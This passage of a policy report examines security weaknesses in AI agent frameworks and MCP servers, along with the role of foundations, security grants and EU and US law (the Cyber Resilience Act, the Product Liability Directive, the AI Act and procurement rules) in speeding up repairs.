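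Zhou and colleagues examined logins on 7,973 live servers that they found through search engines for internet-connected machines. Anyone could use the tools on 3,233 of them (41%) without logging in. Most of the open servers they looked at were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a company that had meant to keep the server internal. Padilla found that 91.8% of audited servers lacked OAuth, compared with 70% in Zhou and colleagues' data. The two studies found their servers in different ways, and many servers without OAuth use a fixed password or key instead. Padilla traces the problem to MCP's origins as a protocol for programs on one computer. Its designers later added web access without matching security defaults.

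A specification can also spread a weak practice. The March 2025 version recommended dynamic client registration, which lets an unknown program register itself with a server. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that offered it and found flaws in how 115 of them handled it. Many of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The July 2026 specification deprecates the feature, but it still works. MCP's new policy gives developers at least twelve months' notice before the project removes anything, which gives volunteers time to adapt but also keeps a risky feature in use during that period.

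### The official libraries

Most developers use an official library instead of writing the MCP protocol's code themselves, so a check added to the library can reach their servers at the next update even if they never read the rule. The MCP project updated its four main libraries on the day it published the July specification.

Omissions spread in the same way. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the specification with the official libraries and found 13 rules that the Python library didn't enforce and 19 that the TypeScript library didn't. For example, the Python library accepted 1001 in a field that should hold a number between 0 and 1. Both libraries also accepted any text in two fields meant for web addresses, and all 32 public servers the team tested accepted malformed addresses in both fields. MCP's official test suite had missed all of these gaps.

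A malformed address does no harm unless a program later opens or displays it, so the 32 servers weren't necessarily in danger. But the result is good evidence that what a library checks, or fails to check, carries over to the servers built on it. When software can enforce a rule, changing the library is probably the best option MCP's maintainers have. They do most of the work, and server developers mainly have to update.

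### What foundations require

A foundation can make security practices a condition of membership. The Agentic AI Foundation asks applicants for "clear governance and security practices" in Agentic AI Foundation's *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF*, but it doesn't specify any there. Surtani (2026), in *Catch Them Early*, describes the current entry rules, which have three levels:

| Level | Main conditions |
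|---|---|
| Sandbox | Working software, a named active maintainer, and either early outside interest or a convincing case that the project is needed |
| Growth | Two unrelated organisations using it in production, code from at least two organisations over six months, and an accepted growth plan |
| Impact | Wide-scale use |

The foundation judges projects on adoption, community and commitment to the foundation. Surtani, its chief technology officer, doesn't mention a requirement to accept private vulnerability reports or fix flaws within a set time. Sandbox projects get shared infrastructure but no funding or security scanning, although new projects with one maintainer may need funding and scanning the most.

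Other foundations have more specific requirements. The OpenWallet Foundation's *Security Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* requires every repository to have or link to a policy for reporting flaws. The Academy Software Foundation's *Project Lifecycle* requires a passing badge from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) certifying basic good practice. A reporting policy might take a maintainer an hour or two to write and would have given Padilla somewhere to send reports, though it doesn't guarantee a reply or a fix.

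The Agentic AI Foundation could copy the OpenWallet rule, but few agent frameworks would have to follow it. In October 2026 the foundation hosted MCP, the harness Goose, and a handful of other protocols and tools, but not LangChain, CrewAI or LlamaIndex. It influences frameworks mostly indirectly, through MCP. A working group is writing what the foundation calls an industry benchmark for secure agents, which could later become an entry requirement.

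Foundations and companies have also started shared teams to handle the large number of reports. Poireault lists five that appeared between May and July 2026: Project Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Chainguard's Athena, the Linux Foundation's Akrites, an alliance of financial firms, and one led by NVIDIA. Banks had told Chainguard's security chief that AI models were finding flaws the banks were "not equipped to fix". The teams are too new to judge by results. Lightwell is aimed at Red Hat's business customers, so a volunteer project will benefit only if Lightwell's fixes also reach the project's own code.

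### Where the money goes

| Programme | Amount | Recipients | Agent projects among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Secure Open Source Fund, sessions 1–3 | $670,000 in the third session | 138 projects | AutoGPT and others |
| GitHub Secure Open Source Fund, session 4 | Over $500,000 | 50 projects | LangChain, Deep Agents, OpenClaw, n8n-MCP and others |
| Joint grant of March 2026 | $12.5 million | Open-source projects, through Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | Not established |
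| Project Lightwell | $5 billion | Red Hat's business customers | Not established |

The joint grant came from Anthropic, Amazon, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Alpha-Omega is a Linux Foundation project that pays for security work. The money is meant to help maintainers deal with AI-driven threats, according to Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*. Although the grant is large for this field, it is small relative to the need. An equal split among the 7,647 repositories that Segal and colleagues linked to published advisories would give each about $1,600.

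GitHub's fund is the clearest case of money reaching agent projects. According to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*, each project in the fourth session gets $10,000, with $6,000 paid during a three-week training course and $2,000 after each of two security checks, at six and twelve months. Holding back part of the money gives maintainers a reason to keep up the new practices. GitHub also lists Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public funder of open-source software, as a partner but doesn't give it a financial role.

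Most of the reported results are new procedures. OpenClaw's maintainers wrote a plan for handling security incidents and audited their automated builds. AutoGPT's maintainers set up a scanner for every proposed change and listed 28 further tasks, according to GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale*. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports that 99% of projects in the third session finished with GitHub's core security features enabled. It is hard to judge how much the session changed without knowing what share had them enabled at the start. These results also don't show whether the projects now fix flaws faster.

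The grants are also too small to pay for much repair work. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, $10,000 would cover the work on about 12 valid reports at eight hours each. OpenClaw averages more advisories than that in a week. The course may well make OpenClaw's maintainers more efficient, but the project also needs more people.

### Repairs before more bug-finding

Lbath and colleagues advise funders to pay for review, patches and backports before paying for more bug-finding. They describe this advice as an untested deduction from their data. We can test the logic on the volunteer project from the section on maintainers' capacity, which has 80 hours a month for 40 reports, a quarter of them valid.

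| What a funder adds each month | Flaws fixed per month |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.7 |
| 20 more reports of the same quality | 5.7, with a longer queue |
| 60 hours of skilled help with triage and repairs | 10 |
| 80 hours of outside checking, so that only valid reports arrive | 10 |

More reports help here only if they describe worse flaws than those already waiting. An hour of outside checking helps nearly as much as an hour of repair work, so funders should add it to Lbath and colleagues' list. If the same project received only ten reports a month, it would spend 35 hours on them and have 45 to spare, so paying for an audit would be the better choice. PraisonAI's example suggests that even a large audit can be worthwhile where maintainers can keep up.

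Evidence on backports also supports the advice. Users adopted backported fixes sooner in the npm data, and Linux maintainers accepted every backport that one AI agent submitted, according to Lbath and colleagues. But Linux has experienced reviewers, and a small agent project might have nobody who can check such backports.

A funder could settle the question fairly cheaply by randomly assigning projects with a backlog to receive either paid repair time or an audit, then counting the fixes each group has released after a year.

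### Burdens, favourites and gatekeepers

Volunteers can reasonably object to new rules from companies that use their work for free, especially when the rules demand a lot of work. Signed build records take almost no effort once a project has trusted publishing, and two-factor login takes a few minutes to set up. Rewriting a server for a new specification can take days, and promising to answer every report within a week is a permanent job. Two days of work is trivial for Microsoft but may take up a whole weekend for the developer of a small MCP server. Registries and foundations can fairly require the quick measures from everyone, but they should pay for the ones that require days of work or a permanent commitment.

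The complaint that money goes to famous projects is largely accurate. GitHub invited OpenClaw because it was the site's fastest-growing open-source project, and two of the 50 places in that session went to LangChain and Deep Agents, both owned by the same company. There is a good case for concentrating money this way, because a repair to a popular library protects far more people. But companies with paying customers should need the money less, and a funder could ask them to match it.

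There are also too many small projects to fund with grants. A $10,000 grant for each of the 3,233 open servers in Zhou and colleagues' study would cost about $32 million in total, and many are demonstrations that don't need protection. Better library defaults and hosting with a built-in login can reach such servers without anyone choosing which ones deserve help.

Central bodies can also shut small projects out. According to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026), each of eight Platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation appoints one person to the committee that reviews new projects. Platinum membership costs $350,000, and the foundation advertises a say in project approvals as one of the benefits. Outsiders can watch the committee's meetings, which helps them notice unfair decisions, but they can't vote.

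The foundation has admitted that its first rules were too strict. Surtani writes that they let in only "work that has already won", and the Sandbox level is meant to correct that. Sandbox projects have a year to apply for the next level, and if they don't, the committee discusses archiving them. But to move up, a project needs code from at least two organisations, which a sound tool with one careful author may never have. The foundation plans to publish how many projects it accepts, promotes and archives each year, so outsiders can see whether small projects advance.

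## What law and public procurement can change

A foundation can reject a project but can't make anyone maintain it, and governments have little more power to do so. If a law required the unpaid developer of an MCP server to fix every flaw within a week, the developer could delete the repository instead, leaving copies in use that nobody maintains. A company that sells a product built on that server, however, has customers and income to lose, and a regulator can fine it or stop its sales. The EU has therefore put most of the legal duties on such companies.

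### Who has duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation 2024/2847, sets security rules for software and hardware that can connect to a device or network and that somebody supplies commercially in the EU. The duties depend on a person's or organisation's role:

| Role | Who has it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A person or company that develops a product, or has it developed, and supplies it commercially under its own name | Full duties, backed by fines |
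| Open-source steward | An organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use and keeps it viable | Light duties, no fines |
| Neither | Individuals who publish software without making money from it, and contributors who don't control the project | No duties |

A free product can still be commercial, for instance if its maker uses it to sell other services. How a project funds its development doesn't affect whether it is commercial, so accepting one of GitHub's security grants doesn't make a maintainer a manufacturer. Package registries and code hosts don't take on a seller's duties just by hosting software.

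In July 2026, the European Commission published guidance on cases that are less clear. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a company offering both a paid and a free version of its open-source software is a steward for the free one, while an individual who does the same has no duties for it. But free software can also count as commercial if it helps its maker earn money from something else. LangChain gives its framework away and sells a hosted service, so a regulator could plausibly treat it as either a steward or a manufacturer of the framework. The guidance isn't binding, so a court may have to decide such cases.

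Many agents fall largely outside the Act. Software that runs on the provider's servers usually counts as a service rather than a product, unless it supports something the customer installs. AWS's hosted harness would probably be exempt for this reason, although a separate law, the NIS2 Directive, covers larger cloud providers. A retailer that builds an agent for its own staff isn't a manufacturer under the Act, because it doesn't supply the agent to anyone else.

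### Reports now, repairs from December 2027

Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026, and the main duties begin on 11 December 2027. The European Commission confirmed both dates in July in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, and *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026) gave the same dates on 7 December.

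A manufacturer must now send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning it. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Severe incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the second. An attack like the one on Microsoft's agent-framework package would probably count as a severe incident, because it put malicious code on users' machines. The manufacturer must also tell affected users what they can do in response. These duties cover even products that were on sale before September.

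Reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Act does not require the reports to be published, although *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) describes them as public. Once a remedy exists, ENISA adds the flaw to a European database with the manufacturer's agreement. This could help with flaws that never get a CVE number.

For now, a company can meet its reporting duties without repairing anything. The deadline for the final report starts only when a remedy is available, so a company that never produces one never has to file it. The duty to repair is among those that start in December 2027:

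| Manufacturer's duty from December 2027 | Where on the route it helps | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Check components before building them into a product | Keeps known flaws out of new products | The depth of the check depends on the risk |
| Report a component's flaw to its maintainer and share any fix the company has written | Reporting and building | The maintainer doesn't have to reply or accept the fix |
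| Fix flaws in the whole product, including its components, "without delay" | Uptake by dependents | No fixed number of days |
| Support the product for at least five years, unless its expected life is shorter | Abandoned components | Covers the product, not the original project |
| Ship secure default settings and, where applicable, automatic security updates | Installed, left on | No list of safeguards that agents must have |
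| Publish details of fixed flaws and give a contact address for reports | Reporting and warnings | The company may delay details until users can patch |

For the component check, the Act suggests looking at a component's history of security updates, searching vulnerability databases, or running extra tests. These methods would favour PraisonAI, with its 120 fixed flaws, over an MCP server that nobody has updated for a year.

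The support period could matter a lot for agents because their components are short-lived. LangChain, for example, has already archived its experimental package. A company that sold a product containing it would have to fix any later flaw itself or replace the package. The company may support only the latest version if users can move to it for free and without extra costs for their systems.

Manufacturers also have to release security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, which would remove a common reason to postpone updates. The rule doesn't apply to a volunteer's library, however, so a manufacturer that uses such a library may still receive its fixes mixed with other changes.

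Another gap is in the software bill of materials, the list of components that each manufacturer has to keep. The list must include only the product's top-level dependencies, but most of an agent's packages are indirect dependencies. A company that lists only the minimum could easily overlook a flaw in an indirect dependency, even though it has to fix that flaw too.

The main duties apply to a product that reached the market before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A security patch usually isn't a substantial modification, but a new feature can be. Most agent makers add features so often that this exemption will probably matter little to them.

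### Three invented cases

Suppose a developer spends evenings writing an MCP server that searches library catalogues, and publishes it for free on a page with a donation button. A foundation hosts the agent framework that many people use with the server, and a company sells a downloadable research agent built on both.

The author has no duties under the Act. ORC WG's *Open source projects*, a draft by a working group that helps open-source projects with the law, reaches the same conclusion for any individual who doesn't monetise a project. The donation button shouldn't change this. The Act lists donations above a project's costs as a possible sign of commerce, but the Commission's guidance accepts a donation link even then, as long as the donations aren't in effect a price for access. Selling a version with extra features would make the author a manufacturer.

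The foundation is a steward. From December 2027 it needs a written security policy that encourages developers to handle flaws well and share information about them, and it has to cooperate with regulators. If it takes part in developing the framework, it has to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and it has to report severe incidents on the systems it provides for development, such as a hijacked build server. It doesn't have to fix anything or provide five years of support for the framework.

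The foundation doesn't have to report yet, though some summaries give the impression that it does. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes stewards' reporting duties alongside manufacturers' and gives a date only for manufacturers. Stewards' duties come from Article 24, which isn't among the articles that took effect early. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* accordingly describes stewards as reporting "once applicable".

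The company is a manufacturer. At 9:00 one Monday in 2028, it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the library server to read customers' files. The early warning is due by 9:00 on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 9:00 on Thursday. The company tells its customers to switch the server off and writes to the author, who is away and doesn't answer. It still has to repair its product, so its engineers fix their own copy, release an update the following Monday and send the author the fix. The final report is due two weeks after the first remedy, which may well have been the advice to switch the server off rather than the update.

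The company's customers are protected once they install the update, but anyone else who downloads the original server still gets the flaw until its author returns and merges the fix. If the author never returns, the company can publish its repaired copy as a fork, as Zed did with Anthropic's Postgres server, but the Act doesn't require this.

If the flaw had been discovered in December 2026, the company would have had the same reporting deadlines and duty to inform customers, but the Act would not yet have required it to repair the product or send the author a fix.

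### The first three months of reporting

Brombach noted that ENISA's platform was not yet available on 3 September, but Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) described it as live by 14 September. Manufacturers therefore had almost no time to try it before the duty began.

Interviewed in *CRA vulnerability reporting with Daniel Thompson* (Bressers, 2026), Thompson considered the September duty "not too bad" but expected the later ones to add much more. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a company's early warning only has to indicate that it has a reportable event and name the EU countries where the product is available.

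But that interview came out three days after the duty began, and it can't replace figures on how many companies reported or how quickly repairs followed. Many companies may not know that they have to report. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, up from the year before. Greenbone sells security tools and benefits from alarm about deadlines, but it didn't conduct the survey.

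A company may have to report a single break-in separately under this Act, NIS2 and data protection law. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a proposal for one entry point for all these reports. The Council of the EU (2026) was still negotiating the proposal's cyber provisions in June. A single portal would reduce companies' paperwork, but it wouldn't change how soon they repair a flaw.

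### Liability for damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets people claim compensation for damage caused by defective products, including software. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. According to the introduction to the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer can be liable for damage caused by a lack of security updates.

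The Directive excludes open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so the library server's author is again exempt. The company that built the server into its agent is liable for the whole product, including the server.

The Directive doesn't cover all the damage that agent failures typically cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, property damage, or the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. If a hijacked agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim. A business that loses its customer database can't claim under the Directive, and neither can someone whose only loss is money from a bank account. Both would have to rely on their contracts or other national laws.

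Liability could still encourage companies to install fixes, because ignoring an advisory would look bad in court. Nobody can measure this effect yet. Each country has to put the Directive into its own law, and the first judgments are probably years away.

### The AI Act's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption doesn't cover prohibited uses, high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots whose users must be told they are talking to a machine. A general agent framework will usually be exempt or count only as a component, but a company that uses it to build a hiring agent is not exempt.

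The AI Act also exempts people who publish free tools and components from supplying technical information to the makers of high-risk systems. This protects volunteers from demands they couldn't meet, but a company that needs the information has to work it out from the code or pay someone to do so.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have adequate cybersecurity. A product meets this requirement if it satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and shows this in its declaration of conformity. An amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Until those duties apply, the AI Act will do little to speed up fixes in agent frameworks.

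### What public buyers can ask for

Governments can also set security conditions on the software they buy. From December 2027, EU countries must consider the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, including the manufacturer's ability to handle flaws, when they buy products the Act covers. Public buyers can set stricter conditions, such as requiring agents to have network isolation on by default or asking suppliers how many days they took to adopt each of last year's framework fixes. The suppliers' answers would provide data on adoption lag, which nobody now publishes for agent software.

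Safety conditions in public contracts work only on suppliers who want those contracts. Suppose a hypothetical company makes a 10% profit on public sales, before spending €200,000 a year to meet the conditions. Complying is profitable only if its public sales exceed €2 million a year. A large supplier will comply and a small one may stop bidding, so buyers should choose the few conditions that protect users most.

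From 2022, White House policy required US federal agencies to collect statements from software suppliers that they followed secure development practices. Agencies didn't need a statement for open-source software they downloaded for free, or from the makers of components inside a product. In January 2026, the Office of Management and Budget used memorandum M-26-05 to withdraw this requirement and let each agency decide what assurance it needs. Different agencies may therefore ask a supplier for different assurances, or for none.

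CISA's patch deadlines apply directly to operators. A November 2021 directive required civilian federal agencies to fix flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, by default within two weeks, or within six months if the flaw's CVE number dated from before 2021. This is one of the few rules that cover the installation stage, where the Cyber Resilience Act relies mostly on defaults and automatic updates.

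The deadline starts only after CISA has evidence of an attack. An agency that took the full two weeks to fix a flaw like the one in Langflow, which attackers exploited within a day, would have been exposed for most of that time, though the deadline would still help against later attackers. It doesn't bind private companies or volunteers, but a company can adopt the same catalogue and deadlines.

Agencies also lack an agreed way to describe the safeguards they want in an agent. The US standards agency, NIST, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 that includes work on security and on how agents identify themselves. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, but buyers can write them into contracts. A standard description of each safeguard and its default setting would be especially useful because it would let agencies compare harnesses without reading their code.

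The White House accord of September 2026 has less to do with open-source maintainers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in December. The accord is voluntary and covers only its signatories, which don't include LangChain, CrewAI, Microsoft or most MCP server developers. It might improve frameworks that the signatories own, such as Google's ADK, if the auditors look at them.

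### Are duties on commercial users worth it?

The main argument for placing duties on companies is that they control delays that maintainers can't shorten. A company that builds a framework into its product knows how the product uses it and decides when to move to a fixed version. A wait of several months, which is common in npm, would be hard to defend as "without delay" for a serious flaw. Fines of up to €15 million, or 2.5% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, give companies good reason to update sooner.

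The duty to report flaws upstream is more likely to cause trouble. Take a project whose volunteers spend two hours assessing a valid report and six more repairing the flaw. Suppose that 25 companies use the project and all report the same flaw, and that one of them sends a tested fix, which cuts the six hours to two. The other 24 reports each take half an hour to read and close as duplicates. The volunteers then spend

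2 + 2 + 24 × 0.5 = 16 hours

on a flaw that would have taken them 8 with a single report and no fix. One report with the tested fix would have taken 4. Sharing fixes therefore saves the volunteers time only if companies coordinate. A steward could collect the reports and pass on one, and its security policy would be a sensible place to arrange this. An independent author with no steward has nobody to do it.

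Even a good fix may go unmerged, especially if the project's author has left. A company that submits a patch and gets no reply has done what the Act requires, but users of the original project are no safer. The law therefore protects compliant companies' customers much more reliably than it protects other users of the same code.

Companies complain mainly about paperwork and long support. *Cyber Resilience Act* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a developer, Ron Elemans, who calls the 2027 requirements "extremely heavy" and believes that the five-year support period restarts whenever someone buys an app. The Commission's guidance suggests that it doesn't, since later downloads of the same version don't put a new product on the market. Elemans is right, though, that supporting old operating systems for years is expensive. A November press release from Germany, *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) verschlanken / Mittelständische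 Unternehmen entlasten* (2026), calls for a slimmer law to relieve mid-sized firms.

The law already lets most manufacturers assess their own products, and small firms can use simpler documents and aren't fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. The final guidance also reduces the risk that a routine security fix triggers heavy compliance work, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance*. This matters for fix lag because a company that had to reassess its product for every patch would release fewer patches.

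The Act does not cover volunteers, so they have no legal reason to withdraw their projects. Some may still withdraw them if they misread the rules or a company's lawyers send them a long questionnaire. Others may refuse a paid support contract to avoid coming under the Act, although the guidance allows them to offer optional support separately. The Act also provides for voluntary security certificates, which users or public bodies could pay for, so that many companies could rely on one check of a popular framework. The Commission can set up such a scheme but is not required to.

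The 24-hour warnings are risky because they tell several national teams about flaws that have no fix yet. If Madhavapeddy is right that a rumour is enough for an AI agent to build an exploit, a leak could bring in many more attackers. The Act lets the team that first receives a report delay sharing it in exceptional circumstances, and it requires strict handling of unfixed flaws. Early warnings are easier to justify for these flaws than for flaws that are still secret, because at least one attacker already knows about each of them.

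Reporting alone is therefore a weak measure, and the case for the Act depends mostly on the repair duties. The Commission must assess how well the reporting platform works by September 2028, but the full review of the Act isn't due until December 2030. Regulators could learn more, and sooner, by asking a sample of manufacturers when they adopted each framework fix before and after December 2027, and comparing any change in timing with that for similar software the Act doesn't cover.
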